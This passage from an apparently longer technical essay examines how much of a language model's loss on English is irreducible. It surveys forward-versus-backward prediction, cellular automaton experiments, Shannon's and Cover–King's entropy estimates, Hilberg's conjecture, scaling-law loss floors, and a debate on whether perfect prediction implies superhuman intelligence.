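| 55.6 million | 0.26% | 1.64% |
| 162 million | 0.49% | 2.07% |
| 405 million | 0.76% | 2.65% |

The largest English models in the table had losses of 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards. The difference is 0.032 bits per token, or about 8 bits over a full window, so the forward model typically assigns a window of English text about 250 times the probability that the backward model does. In French, the difference is about 27 bits per window.

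Models predicted text better forwards than backwards in every language tested at this size. In separate runs on eight languages, the extra loss from predicting backwards ranged from 0.61 percent in English to 2.4 percent in Greek and French. With 1.6 billion parameters, this gap grew from 1.67 to 2.81 percent in Vietnamese and from 1.07 to 1.85 percent in Finnish. It also grew as the window lengthened from 16 to 512 tokens. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gap, since four repetitions in Greek gave 2.46 percent, plus or minus 0.18. Tokenization doesn't explain it either, because fitting the tokenizer to reversed text left the gap unchanged.

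Since the entropy is the same in both directions, the largest English backward model in the table must have an excess loss of at least 0.032 bits per token. Lower limits on the excess loss for natural text can rarely be found without estimating the entropy. This one is weak, though, because two models equally far from the optimum would show no gap, so the comparison puts no limit on the excess loss of the forward model, which is the kind people use.

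### Why backwards might be harder

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that text contains steps that are easier to carry out than to reverse. They tested this on lines that give two primes below 100,000 and then their product, using 100 million such pairs. Each line has 25.4 bits of entropy. With the primes first, a 405-million-parameter model had a loss of 32.0 bits, and the excess over the entropy came from imperfect multiplication. With the product first, the loss was about 43 bits, including about 12 bits on the larger prime that were all excess.

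There are fewer than 10,000 primes below 100,000, and a short program can try them all in a fraction of a second, so the result doesn't depend on factoring being infeasible. The experiment measures how much less than this a 24-layer network learned to do between one token and the next.

Products of primes are rare in prose, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also propose a milder mechanism. Suppose each line of a text has 25 random bits $x_1, \dots, x_{25}$, followed by 25 more, where $y_1 = x_1$ and every later $y_i$ records whether $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ differ. Each $y_i$ depends on at most two earlier bits, but the first $x$ that a model reading backwards has to predict, $x_{25}$, depends on all 25 of the $y$'s. Sparse rules, which use few bits, generally have inverses that use more, and networks in their tests learned sparse rules more easily. They speculate that languages evolve toward rules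 that are sparse in the forward direction because people have to learn them that way. They haven't tested this on real languages, and they leave open whether backward models can't represent the necessary rules or merely fail to learn them.

Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, uses theory alone to reach a different conclusion. The paper argues that next-token training is insensitive to the direction of the text, and predicts indistinguishable learning curves for a corpus and its reversal. The lowest achievable loss is indeed the same for both. But the proof reverses both the text and the network's mask, which determines the tokens a prediction may use. With both reversed, the network still predicts each word from the words that originally came before it, so its loss can't change. Training on reversed text normally leaves the mask unchanged, so the network has to predict earlier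 words from later ones, a task the theorem doesn't cover. Sahasrabudhe also cites reports of nearly identical curves, but a gap of under 1 percent could easily look like no gap on a graph.

When the same data is written in two different orders, the model with the higher loss can be the more skilful one. Finzi and colleagues trained models of 1 to 160 million parameters on records of online chess games, with the final position written either after the moves or before them. The moves determine the position, so the total entropy is the same in both orders. The losses were also the same at small computing budgets, but at larger ones the loss was higher with the position first. The models trained in that harder order were nevertheless better afterwards at judging which side had the advantage, and about as good at chess puzzles.

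### Rule 30

Cellular automata allow a cleaner test because the experimenter knows the exact entropy. In an elementary cellular automaton, every cell in a row is 0 or 1, and all cells change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 30, the new value is the left neighbour's old value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1. If the ends of the row are joined, 00100 becomes 01110 and then 11001.

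Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to take a row of 64 cells and predict its state after 48 steps of a fixed update rule. The starting row determines the result, so the entropy of the result given the start is zero for every rule. The networks soon learned rule 15, which gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so that 48 steps only shift the row. They made no progress on rule 30, where their loss stayed near the maximum of one bit per cell, almost all of it excess. An ordinary program can compute the final row with only 3,072 cell updates, but these networks had at most nine layers in which to do the equivalent of 48 successive steps.

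With eight steps of rule 30 instead of 48, the networks did learn to predict the later row from the earlier one, and their loss reached the entropy. When they had to predict the earlier row from the later one, their loss stayed above the entropy at every row length tested.

Finzi and colleagues treat rule 30 as a conjectured one-way function, but a fast program can invert the eight steps used here. For each step, the program tries all four possible values of two adjacent cells in the previous row. Together with the known later row, those two cells determine the cell to their left, then the next one, and so on round the ring. The program therefore checks at most $4^8 = 65{,}536$ histories, however long the row is. The gap in this experiment shows what these networks failed to learn, and the best efficient program could have a much lower loss.

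### Inferring what the author chose

To predict the culprit's name in Sutskever's murder mystery, a model has to work it out from the evidence. Finzi and colleagues point out that the mystery's author may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues to fit.

One experiment reproduces this situation on a small scale with rule 30. A program draws 32 random bits, runs the rule for four steps, and then deletes the first $h$ of the original bits. The network receives the remaining $32-h$ bits and has to predict the 32 bits of the result. Generating an example this way is easy, but to predict the result, the network has to infer the deleted bits from the part of the result it has already seen.

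One way to do so is to run the rule on all $2^h$ possible versions of the original row and drop each version once its output contradicts the actual result. With one bit missing, there are two versions. Their outputs can differ only within four cells of the missing bit, because influence spreads by at most one cell per step. At the first cell where they differ, the predictor incurs a loss of 1 bit. It then knows the missing bit and can predict the rest with certainty. In general, a perfect predictor's loss over the whole line is $h$ bits.

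Finzi and colleagues trained three-layer networks for every $h$ from 0 to 5. In each case the loss fell to $h$ bits, so these limited networks became essentially perfect predictors. Memorisation can't account for this, because training ran for 20,000 steps with 1,536 rows per step, which covers less than 1 percent of the $2^{32}$ possible rows.

But the training computation needed to get there grew exponentially with $h$. That is consistent with the networks testing every version, although we can't tell from the loss curves alone whether they did. Five missing bits leave only 32 versions to test. If each further bit doubled the computation, 25 missing bits would take about a million times as much as five, even though the author's work would hardly change.

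Some inference of this kind takes little compute. In a companion experiment, each text had 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, and a random table set the probability of each symbol based on the one before it. A three-layer network received the table with some entries missing. It could estimate those entries by counting which symbols followed which in the text so far. The program that generated the text never did this counting. The network learned both to read the table and to count, and its loss came close to the theoretical minimum within 3,000 training steps.

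These experiments show that training can teach a network to make inferences the author never made, but they don't show how much computation such inferences take in natural text. The clues in a novel may narrow down the suspects with little computation, as counting does for the table, or the reader may have to work through many combinations. An author who wants readers to have a chance of solving the mystery will presumably avoid clues that require such a search.

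### Rule 54 and shortcuts

A predictor that lacks the compute to simulate a source may still find shortcuts. The cellular automaton Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row of cells and change in regular ways when they collide. Someone who knows the gliders and their collisions can predict much of a later row without calculating every step in between. But a list of gliders and collisions is much longer than the rule itself, which fits in eight bits.

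Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the row after 64 steps of rule 54. In the direct version, a network predicted the final row straight from the first. In the looped version, it wrote out the row after every four steps, making 16 short predictions instead of one long one. They trained networks of many sizes and measured the loss and the length of the learned program, estimated from the number of bits needed to reproduce the training.

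At small budgets the direct networks did better. As the budget grew, their predictions improved and their learned programs got longer. Beyond a certain budget, the looped networks suddenly did better, and the best learned program became much shorter. Finzi and colleagues infer that the direct networks had learned regularities about gliders, while the looped ones had learned the rule and applied it repeatedly. Writing out the row only two, four or eight times gave no advantage, probably because each prediction still covered too many steps.

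A limited predictor can therefore contain knowledge that a better one doesn't need. It isn't clear how often this happens with natural text. The looped networks had the correct intermediate rows to learn from, but books and web pages rarely record every step that led to the next word. Finzi and colleagues expect that increasing computation within realistic limits will reveal more structure in natural data.

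### Reasoning before each token

An ordinary language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, however hard the token is to predict. If some of its loss on natural text comes from having too little computation, letting it reason before each prediction should lower that loss.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to read part of a text, write out a chain of reasoning and then predict the next token. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The texts were 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and training concentrated on tokens for which a smaller model's predictions were uncertain. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on 200 held-out problems. Its three columns cover tokens for which the starting model's entropy exceeded 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

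| Method | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, direct prediction | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Starting model, with reasoning | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Trained model, with reasoning | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Reasoning beat direct prediction by three to four percentage points, about the same gain as switching to a 32-billion-parameter model that predicts directly. The reasoning model still got more than three quarters of the most uncertain tokens wrong. Some of its gain may come from training on thousands of similar solutions, which the starting model hadn't trained on in this way.

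*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) followed 2,048 uncertain tokens through similar training. Accuracy with reasoning rose from 29 to 55 percent. Accuracy without reasoning stayed at around 48 percent, so nearly half of these supposedly hard tokens didn't need it. Most of the improvement with reasoning therefore made up for its low starting accuracy, and its final advantage was about seven points.

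A model can also do more computation without writing out its reasoning. In *LoopRPT* (2026), a network runs its layers up to four times before it predicts. Training a 2.6-billion-parameter model to use these passes well raised its accuracy on hard tokens by 3.58 points and reduced its average number of passes from 3.51 to 2.28.

All of these results are about accuracy, not log loss. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that fits log loss better. The reward is the log-probability the model gives the actual next token after a chain of reasoning, minus the log-probability a slightly older copy of the model gives it when predicting directly. On average, this reward equals the reduction in log loss.

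They also prove that a predictor does at least as well if it averages its probabilities over many chains of reasoning instead of relying on one. Suppose half of the chains lead it to give the actual token a probability of 0.9 and the other half a probability of 0.1. With one chain at a time, its average loss is 1.74 bits. If it averages the probabilities, it gives the token 0.5 and its loss is 1 bit. Tests that use a single chain can therefore understate how much reasoning could improve prediction.

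This method also works on ordinary web pages, not just on mathematics. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 34.2 to 42.1 after it was trained on web pages alone. This is evidence that training a model to predict web text can improve its reasoning, but test scores don't measure how much reasoning lowers the loss on that text.

Results that do concern probabilities are harder to apply to running text. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning raised the probability of the most uncertain tokens by up to 15 percent relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which lowers the loss on such a token by up to about 0.2 bits. But those tokens came from answers to questions. *REER-PT* (2026) reports that inserting reasoning notes into documents lowered the perplexity of the text that follows by 0.42 to 7.29. Perplexity rises exponentially with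 the average loss. However, the method selects each note for how well it predicts that text, so a note can pass on information about the text without copying its words. Ranard's test with hidden equation endings avoids this problem because the model writes its forecast before seeing the ending.

Gains on mathematics may not carry over to prose, either. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) measured how uncertain a 32-billion-parameter model was about the next token. The entropy of its predictions was about a tenth as high on worked solutions to school mathematics problems as on Wikipedia articles. When the model had to give the answer without any working, the entropy was about as high as on Wikipedia. A school problem has only one correct answer, so this uncertainty came from not having done the calculation. On Wikipedia, some of the uncertainty may also come from calculations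 the model hasn't done, but some comes from facts and choices that the earlier text doesn't reveal, and the entropy doesn't show how much comes from each.

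## How much of the entropy of English is irreducible

All estimates of the entropy of English start from how well a person or machine predicts it, and that predictor's loss exceeds the true entropy by an unknown amount.

Most estimates are in bits per character, since different models divide text into different tokens. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent, English would have $\log_2 27 \approx 4.75$ bits per character. The entropy depends on how much earlier text the predictor has. The entropy rate is the limit that the entropy approaches as this context grows without bound.

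### Shannon's guessing game

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) used people as predictors, because anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows a great deal about its statistics. The subject saw the text up to some point and guessed the next letter until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

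The list of guess counts contains the same information as the text. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn the list back into the text. Shannon used this to derive two bounds. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that take exactly $i$ guesses, the entropy $F$ of the next letter satisfies

$$\sum_{i} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1}) \log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i.$$

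Suppose that 80 percent of letters take one guess, 10 percent take two and 10 percent take three. If every context allows three letters with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.92 bits, the upper bound. The counts would be the same if the next letter were certain in 70 percent of contexts and equally likely to be any of three letters in the rest, but the entropy would then be $0.3 \times \log_2 3$, or 0.48 bits, the lower bound. The counts can't distinguish these cases because they don't record how confident the guesser was.

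The main experiment used 100 samples from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. These are some of the resulting bounds:

| Preceding letters known | Lower bound (bits per character) | Upper bound (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

With 100 letters known, the subject guessed 80 out of 100 letters correctly on the first try. Samples this small are very noisy. For example, the upper bound on entropy was lower with 13 letters known (1.7 bits per letter) than with 14, although an ideal guesser can't do worse with more context. Shannon also expected paragraphs and chapters to contain structure that can't be seen in 100 letters.

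The upper bound holds for any guesser, but Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal one, who always guesses letters in order of their true probability. For a worse guesser, the lower-bound formula can give a figure far above the entropy. Someone guessing the digits of π without knowing them would need one guess, two guesses and so on up to ten about equally often. Both formulas would then give 3.32 bits per digit, but the entropy is zero for a predictor that can compute π. Shannon knew this, and argued from rough calculations that the slack in the lower bound more than made up for his subjects' mistakes. He was assuming that people aren't too far from ideal, and the figure of 0.6 is a lower bound only if that is true.

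### Betting on the next letter

In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet instead of guess, so that their confidence would count. Before each letter, the gambler divides all of their capital among the 27 symbols, and the house pays 27 times the stake on the one that comes next. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formula for turning winnings into an entropy estimate. If $b(x)$ is the product of the fractions bet on the letters that actually came, a starting capital of 1 grows to $S_n = 27^n\, b(x)$ after $n$ letters, and the estimate is

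$$\hat{H} = \log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n = -\frac{1}{n}\log_2 b(x).$$

The right-hand side is the average log loss of a predictor whose probabilities are the gambler's bets. So Cover and King scored people with the same measure that developers now use to train language models.

Their twelve subjects bet on 75 characters from the same Jefferson biography. They could consult the book up to that point and spent an average of five hours each. The average subject's loss was 1.59 bits per character and the best subject's was 1.29. Combining all twelve gave 1.25. The usually quoted figure of 1.34 comes from the average of their winnings. At 1.34 bits per character, one dollar would have grown to about $10^{77}$ dollars.

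Tune's slides state that this estimate of the entropy of English assumes English is ergodic, meaning that averages along one long text converge to the true averages. The estimate then converges to the entropy if the gambler bets the true probabilities. Any other bets earn less and make the estimate too high. People tend to bet too much on unlikely outcomes, which raises it further. The text is also very short, at 75 characters, so a single surprise that adds 10 bits to the total raises the average by 0.13 bits per character.

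Programs took a while to match human subjects. In 1992, a model that predicted each word from the previous two had a loss of 1.75 bits per character on a standard collection of English. A neural network that kept adjusting to the book as it processed the text later reached 1.31 on Cover and King's own passage, about the same as their best subject.

### Loss at longer contexts

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) had language models play Shannon's game with contexts of thousands of characters. They used three public models: OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters each, and Qwen3, with eight billion. They also trained a fourth model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on at most a hundredth as much data as the others.

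Their main test used C4, a large collection of web pages. They averaged the loss over 30,000 pages at each position up to 4,096 tokens, or just under 20,000 characters (half that for their own model). At 100 characters, the losses were within Shannon's bounds. Beyond that, they kept falling slowly but measurably up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, though they disagreed below 100. Their own model did somewhat worse but showed the same pattern.

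The loss on English Wikipedia also kept falling. The loss on poetry from Project Gutenberg was considerably higher and seemed to reach a real plateau, although the test stopped at 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters. Scheibner and colleagues don't know whether the difference comes from the poems themselves or from how much similar text the models had trained on.

About half of the decline came from a growing group of tokens that the models could predict with near certainty. The rest came from a gradual fall in uncertainty about the other tokens. Scheibner and colleagues also tracked their own model during training. Its loss at short contexts soon stopped improving, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. A model that trained for longer might therefore learn more long-range structure.

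There are two reasons to be cautious about interpreting the decline. First, the web pages may be in the models' training data, and a longer context makes a memorised page easier to recognise. Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC news articles to test text published after training, and report a continuing decline across their collections. Second, context length was the same as position on the page in this test, so if the later parts of web pages are more repetitive, the loss would fall even if the distant text did not help prediction.

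A measurement that uses no language model supports the idea that distant text matters. Scheibner and colleagues counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance, and calculated how much one character reveals about the other. The information was tiny, but it persisted over thousands of characters. On web pages, it fell by only about a quarter for each tenfold increase in distance. This persistence could come from a property of the whole page, such as its topic or use of capitals, without any direct link between the two characters.

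### Hilberg's conjecture

Shannon's data seemed to level off at around 100 letters. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that a different curve fits the data at least as well. On that curve, the entropy of the next character is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a context of $N$ characters, so the entropy rate, which is the limit as $N$ grows, is zero. An entropy of 1 bit at 100 characters would become 0.1 bits at 10,000 and 0.01 bits at a million, roughly the length of a long novel.

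Text with a zero entropy rate can still carry information. Here, the total entropy of $N$ characters would grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so a text four times as long would contain twice as much. But far into a very long text, a perfect predictor would almost always assign a probability close to 1 to the actual next character, and the irreducible entropy per character would approach zero.

The measured losses fall far more slowly than Hilberg's curve. Scheibner and colleagues say their curves are consistent with an eventual limit of zero, but that the decline is much slower than the short-context data would suggest. This doesn't refute Hilberg, because the models' losses are only upper limits on the entropy. The true entropy could follow his curve while the models fall further behind it.

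A simple argument suggests that the entropy rate of English is not exactly zero. Any endless text that keeps reporting new facts at a steady rate has a positive entropy rate for a predictor that sees only the text. For example, suppose a ship's log includes one wind reading every 1,000 characters, and each reading has 2 bits of entropy even for someone who has read all the previous ones. The log then has an entropy rate of at least 0.002 bits per character, however long it gets. This argument depends on the assumption that the source keeps supplying new facts at a steady rate, and the lower bound it gives may be very small.

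Łukasz Dębowski later restated the conjecture in a weaker form that doesn't involve the entropy rate. Take two adjacent stretches of text, each $C$ characters long, and ask how much information the first gives about the second. If $H(C)$ is the total entropy of one stretch and the source is stationary, the answer is $2H(C) - H(2C)$. Now suppose that $H(C) = hC + aC^{\beta}$, where $h$ is the entropy rate and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Then

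$$2H(C) - H(2C) = a\,(2 - 2^{\beta})\,C^{\beta}.$$

The terms with $h$ cancel. Under the weaker conjecture, the shared information grows as a power of $C$, which is possible whether or not $h$ is zero.

### Information at every length scale

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, tested the weaker form on 500 digitised books and 500 long scientific documents, using four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each model scored the same 32 tokens repeatedly, with more of the preceding text each time, which removes the problem of position on the page.

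The loss fell with each of twelve successive doublings of the context. The information that one stretch of text gives about the next grew as a power of the stretch's length, with an exponent $\beta$ between 0.56 and 0.66. Hilberg's original curve corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.6, stretches ten times as long share about four times as much information.

Shuffling chunks of the earlier text, except the chunk just before the break, reduced this information, so the order of distant passages matters as well as their words. Unlike in prose, the gain per doubling stayed about the same up to roughly 1,000 characters for computer code and peaked at a few hundred for formal proofs.

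A language model's estimate of shared information could be too high or too low. Lufkin and colleagues therefore also used one of the models to estimate a quantity that can't exceed the true value in the long run, with 96 pairs of stretches in each test. For books, the estimate was about 101 bits when each stretch was 1,024 bytes long and 1,282 bits when each was 65,536 bytes. The shared information grows more slowly than the text. Spread over the second stretch, it saves 0.1 bits per character (one byte in ordinary English) at the shorter length and only 0.02 at the longer.

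If a model's loss at context length $C$ is $h + K C^{-\eta}$, each doubling of $C$ lowers the loss by $2^{-\eta}$ times as much as the previous doubling. Lufkin and colleagues measured $\eta$ from these gains and got values between 0.27 and 0.38. With $\eta = 0.3$, each gain is 81 percent of the previous one, and all the gains still to come add up to only 5.3 times the next one. The loss can therefore fall at every doubling without ever going below a positive limit $h$.

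The models' own uncertainty fell by 1.3 to 1.5 bits per token as the context grew from sixteen tokens to about 100,000 bytes, and their losses stayed within 4 percent of that uncertainty. If the power law held forever, the loss would fall by only about another 0.1 to 0.2 bits per token. Models of this kind usually lose around three bits per token on prose, so the extrapolated limit is well above zero. This is evidence against the models' losses approaching zero, but it does not show how far below them the entropy is.

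### A floor from random grammars

De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, fits a theoretical curve with an explicit floor to the losses that Scheibner and colleagues measured. The theory concerns grammars whose randomly weighted rules build sentences as branching trees. De Giuli assumes that each document has its own version of the grammar, with every rule either on or off. The first time the document uses a rule, a reader learns one bit about its grammar. New rules appear often at the start and then more and more rarely, so the predicted loss falls quickly and then slowly toward a constant.

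The table gives the constants that fit best. The last column converts them with Scheibner and colleagues' figures for characters per token. (De Giuli lists the same values in bits, but assigns three of them to different models.)

| Text | Model | Floor (nats per token) | Floor (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | OLMo 2 | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| Web pages | Llama 3.2 | 2.35 | 0.71 |
| Web pages | Qwen3 | 2.48 | 0.76 |
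| Web pages | Scheibner and colleagues' own | 2.70 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia | OLMo 2 | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| Poetry | OLMo 2 | 3.28 | 1.20 |

The four floors for web pages differ by up to 0.13 bits even though they are for the same kind of text, so at least some of them must contain excess loss. The theory doesn't predict the constant, which De Giuli chose to fit the data. For Llama and Qwen, the measured losses keep falling over the last fivefold increase in context while the fitted curve is already flattening, so their floors are probably too high.

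The estimated floor depends heavily on how fast the fitted curve approaches it. In De Giuli's fits to web pages, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks roughly as the context length to the power −0.64 to −0.79. The decline that Lufkin and colleagues measured on books and scientific papers is much slower. Suppose a model's loss is 0.80 bits per character at 1,000 characters of context and 0.75 at 10,000. The floor would then be 0.74 with an exponent of −0.7, 0.70 with −0.3, and only 0.05 with −0.03. Measurements over a wide range of context lengths can narrow down the exponent, but they can't rule out that it changes beyond that range.

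### A floor from the structure of stories

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the entropy of text from the way it divides into parts. They had a language model split a story into a few coherent chunks, then split each chunk again, and so on down to single tokens or small groups of them. They compared the resulting trees with a random model in which a chunk splits into at most $K$ pieces at random positions.

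In a random sample of 50 stories from Reddit, the random model fitted the chunk sizes best with $K = 4$. Random trees with $K = 4$ have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. Zhong and colleagues measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 925 stories from the same collection. The two measures also roughly agreed for other kinds of text, with lower values for children's stories and higher ones for modern poetry. The random model's entropy grows in proportion to the length of the text, so its entropy rate is positive. If the model described English correctly, Hilberg's original conjecture would be false.

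The match is striking because $K$ was chosen from the chunk sizes, not from the loss. But it can't mean that the stories' trees have 2.5 nats of entropy per token. Apart from any randomness in the chunking, a text determines its own tree, so the text has at least as much entropy as the tree. The text has at most 2.56 nats per token, so a tree with 2.5 would leave only 0.06 for everything the tree doesn't record, including nearly every choice of word. Someone who knew only where the chunks begin and end could then reconstruct most of the story.

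The real trees must therefore be more predictable than the random ones, even if their chunks have similar sizes. As one sign of this, Zhong and colleagues report that the language model's chunks match grammatical clauses much better than random chunks do. They also warn that the entropy is sensitive to how the smallest chunks split, which their theory captures only roughly. They present the trees as accounting for a major part of the uncertainty in text, but not all of it. Their calculation gives no independent lower bound on the entropy of English.

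### The fitted loss floor

The best-known figure for the irreducible loss of language models comes from varying their size and training data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. If the formula holds without limit, only the constant $E$ remains. This is the fitted loss floor, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 nats per token.

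In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data points from one of the original paper's graphs, fitted the same formula again, and got a floor of about 1.82 nats per token. The difference between the two floors is large compared with a model's estimated distance from either one. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original fit puts the loss 0.25 nats per token above the floor, while the newer one puts it 0.16 above.

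The floor of 1.69 nats per token equals 2.44 bits. At 4.5 characters per token, that is 0.54 bits per character, compared with 0.58 for Besiroglu and colleagues' floor. At 4 characters per token, the two figures would be 0.61 and 0.66, so the assumed token length matters more than the choice between the fits. Scheibner and colleagues found that token length ranges from about 3.6 characters for poetry to 4.8 for web pages.

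De Giuli's more recent floors, from 2026, are the limits one fixed model approaches as its context grows. Hoffmann's floor is instead the limit approached as models and training data grow while the context stays within a fixed window. None of these fits varies model size, data and context all at once.

### Whether the floor is the entropy of text

Matthew Barnett used the loss floor from Hoffmann and colleagues in a method for forecasting when AI will transform the economy. A commenter objected that the floor has no necessary connection to the entropy of text. The commenter argued that it is only the loss that one architecture would reach in the limit, with one training method and one dataset, and that other architectures would have different floors.

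Barnett agreed that this is what the fit describes, but said the floor should still equal the entropy of natural language if the family of models is flexible enough, because one can define the entropy as the limit of what models achieve as their capacity grows. He conceded that nobody can be sure larger models would converge to it, and that the limited context window is a reason to think they wouldn't.

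The two positions are closer than they look, because Barnett's claim is conditional. It is correct if the models can represent the true distribution, training finds it, and the curve continues as fitted. The last condition is hard to check. A curve fitted to the networks' losses on 48 steps of rule 30 would have a floor near one bit per cell, even though the entropy was zero. The same would happen with pseudorandom text. For English, the formula's irreducible term will include any loss due to computations that none of the fitted models has learned.

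A limited context window adds loss even when prediction requires no hard computations. Lufkin and colleagues found useful information at distances of up to about 100,000 bytes. Models with a window of a few thousand tokens can't use information beyond that window, and making the models larger won't remove the resulting loss.

The entropy could be higher than the fitted floor, because no model in the fit has reached that floor and improvement may stop sooner than the formula predicts. It could also be lower, for any of the reasons above.

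### Why a loss gives only an upper bound

A predictor's measured loss on test text kept out of its training data gives an upper bound on the entropy, apart from sampling error, because excess loss is never negative. This holds whether the predictor is a person, a word-counting program or a large neural network, and for whichever distribution one takes to be the true one.

No measurement shows how far the entropy of English lies below a model's loss. A better predictor can show that an earlier one had excess loss, meaning loss above the entropy, as happened when losses fell from 1.75 bits per character in 1992 to below 1 today. Excess may remain even when predictors stop improving, because the text may have structure that nobody has yet found a way to use. The gap between forward and backward models shows that the backward ones have some excess, but not whether the forward ones do.

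Agreement between models doesn't show how much of their loss is irreducible, since similar networks trained on similar text can miss the same patterns. A match between a model's loss and its own uncertainty, meaning the loss it would have if its probabilities were true, doesn't show this either. Scheibner and colleagues found a close match for three of their four models. They point out that a very good approximation to the true distribution would produce one, but that other explanations are possible. For example, a predictor that treats pseudorandom text as coin tosses matches perfectly, although nearly all of its loss is reducible.

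A positive lower bound on entropy requires an assumption about how text arises. The bound for the ship's log depends on an assumption about the wind, and Shannon's figure of 0.6 depends on one about his subjects. Without such an assumption, the data are compatible with an entropy slightly or far below the best model's loss.

### What is irreducible for each predictor

The figures in the table are for English. The upper limit of about 0.75 bits per character is based roughly on the losses of the better small models on web pages, given thousands of characters of context. Larger models have lower losses.

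| Predictor | What counts as irreducible | What is known for English |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | The uncertainty left when the predictor knows the state of the world, including the writer's brain | No more than for the Bayes-optimal predictor on average, and zero if physical laws are deterministic. Nobody has measured it. |
| Bayes-optimal | The entropy of the next token given the text so far | At most about 0.75 bits per character on web pages. No measurement gives a positive lower bound, and the limit for endless context could be zero if Hilberg was right. |
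| Best computable | The same entropy, if a program can calculate the true distribution. A predictor that has to learn the distribution also has a one-off loss. | The same upper limit. Nobody knows how long the shortest program for the distribution is, so the one-off loss is unknown. |
| Compute-limited optimum | The lowest loss within a stated limit on time, size or both | At least the Bayes-optimal entropy, and at most the loss of any model that fits within the limit. Nobody knows the size of the gap between the optimum and the entropy. |
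| One model family | The fitted loss floor for that architecture, training method, data and context window | 1.69 or 1.82 nats per token for the models of Hoffmann and colleagues, or about 0.54 to 0.58 bits per character at 4.5 characters per token. Both are extrapolations and don't bound the entropy. |

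## Which sense the superhuman-intelligence argument needs

People who argue about perfect prediction often run three claims together.

- Claim A: the reward for better prediction does not stop at human ability.
- Claim B: a perfect predictor would be superhumanly intelligent.
- Claim C: training a network for lower loss will in practice produce such intelligence.

Claim A can be true without the other two. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of π, rewards performance beyond the human level. A program can excel at either without being generally intelligent. Claim B can also be true without claim C, because real networks might stop improving far short of perfection.

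### What Yudkowsky and Kulveit disagreed about

Yudkowsky's 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, ended with a claim that sounds stronger than claim A. He called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments the next day. He agreed that learning to predict the internet doesn't stop at human level, and that in the limit the task is of unlimited difficulty. But he denied that this distinguishes it from what people do, because part of a brain's work is to predict what the senses will deliver next, and with unlimited resources that task would also require understanding everything that anyone could understand. His example was a friend who analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson, which requires a brain to have a model that predicts the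 combined results of a huge number of particle collisions.

According to Kulveit, people and language models differ in the data they predict, their design, and their limits, but both have to decide how to use scarce resources. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that gives a 20 percent probability to the nonsense word "mongo". Kulveit placed such a mind "way beyond superintelligence" because it would need so much data and computation. A very smart mind with limited resources would hardly use them on lists of made-up words. He also doubted that such a mind would study people's mistakes as closely as Yudkowsky supposed. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is to imitate the process that leads to it, and predicting a random one is like predicting lottery numbers. People try to predict lottery numbers because they would profit from succeeding, but we learn very little about their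 abilities from that.

Yudkowsky answered that he had been rebutting the inference that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. He agreed that the AI's task is no harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if one imagines perfect solutions to both. This reply commits him only to claim A.

Kulveit still objected to the word "harder", which he thought made sense only when each task came with a required level of performance. Predicting text almost perfectly is clearly harder than predicting the signals from one's own retina well enough to live as a typical human. But he saw no way to rank the human task against predicting text as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, because humans can't predict text that well and GPT-4 couldn't do what humans do.

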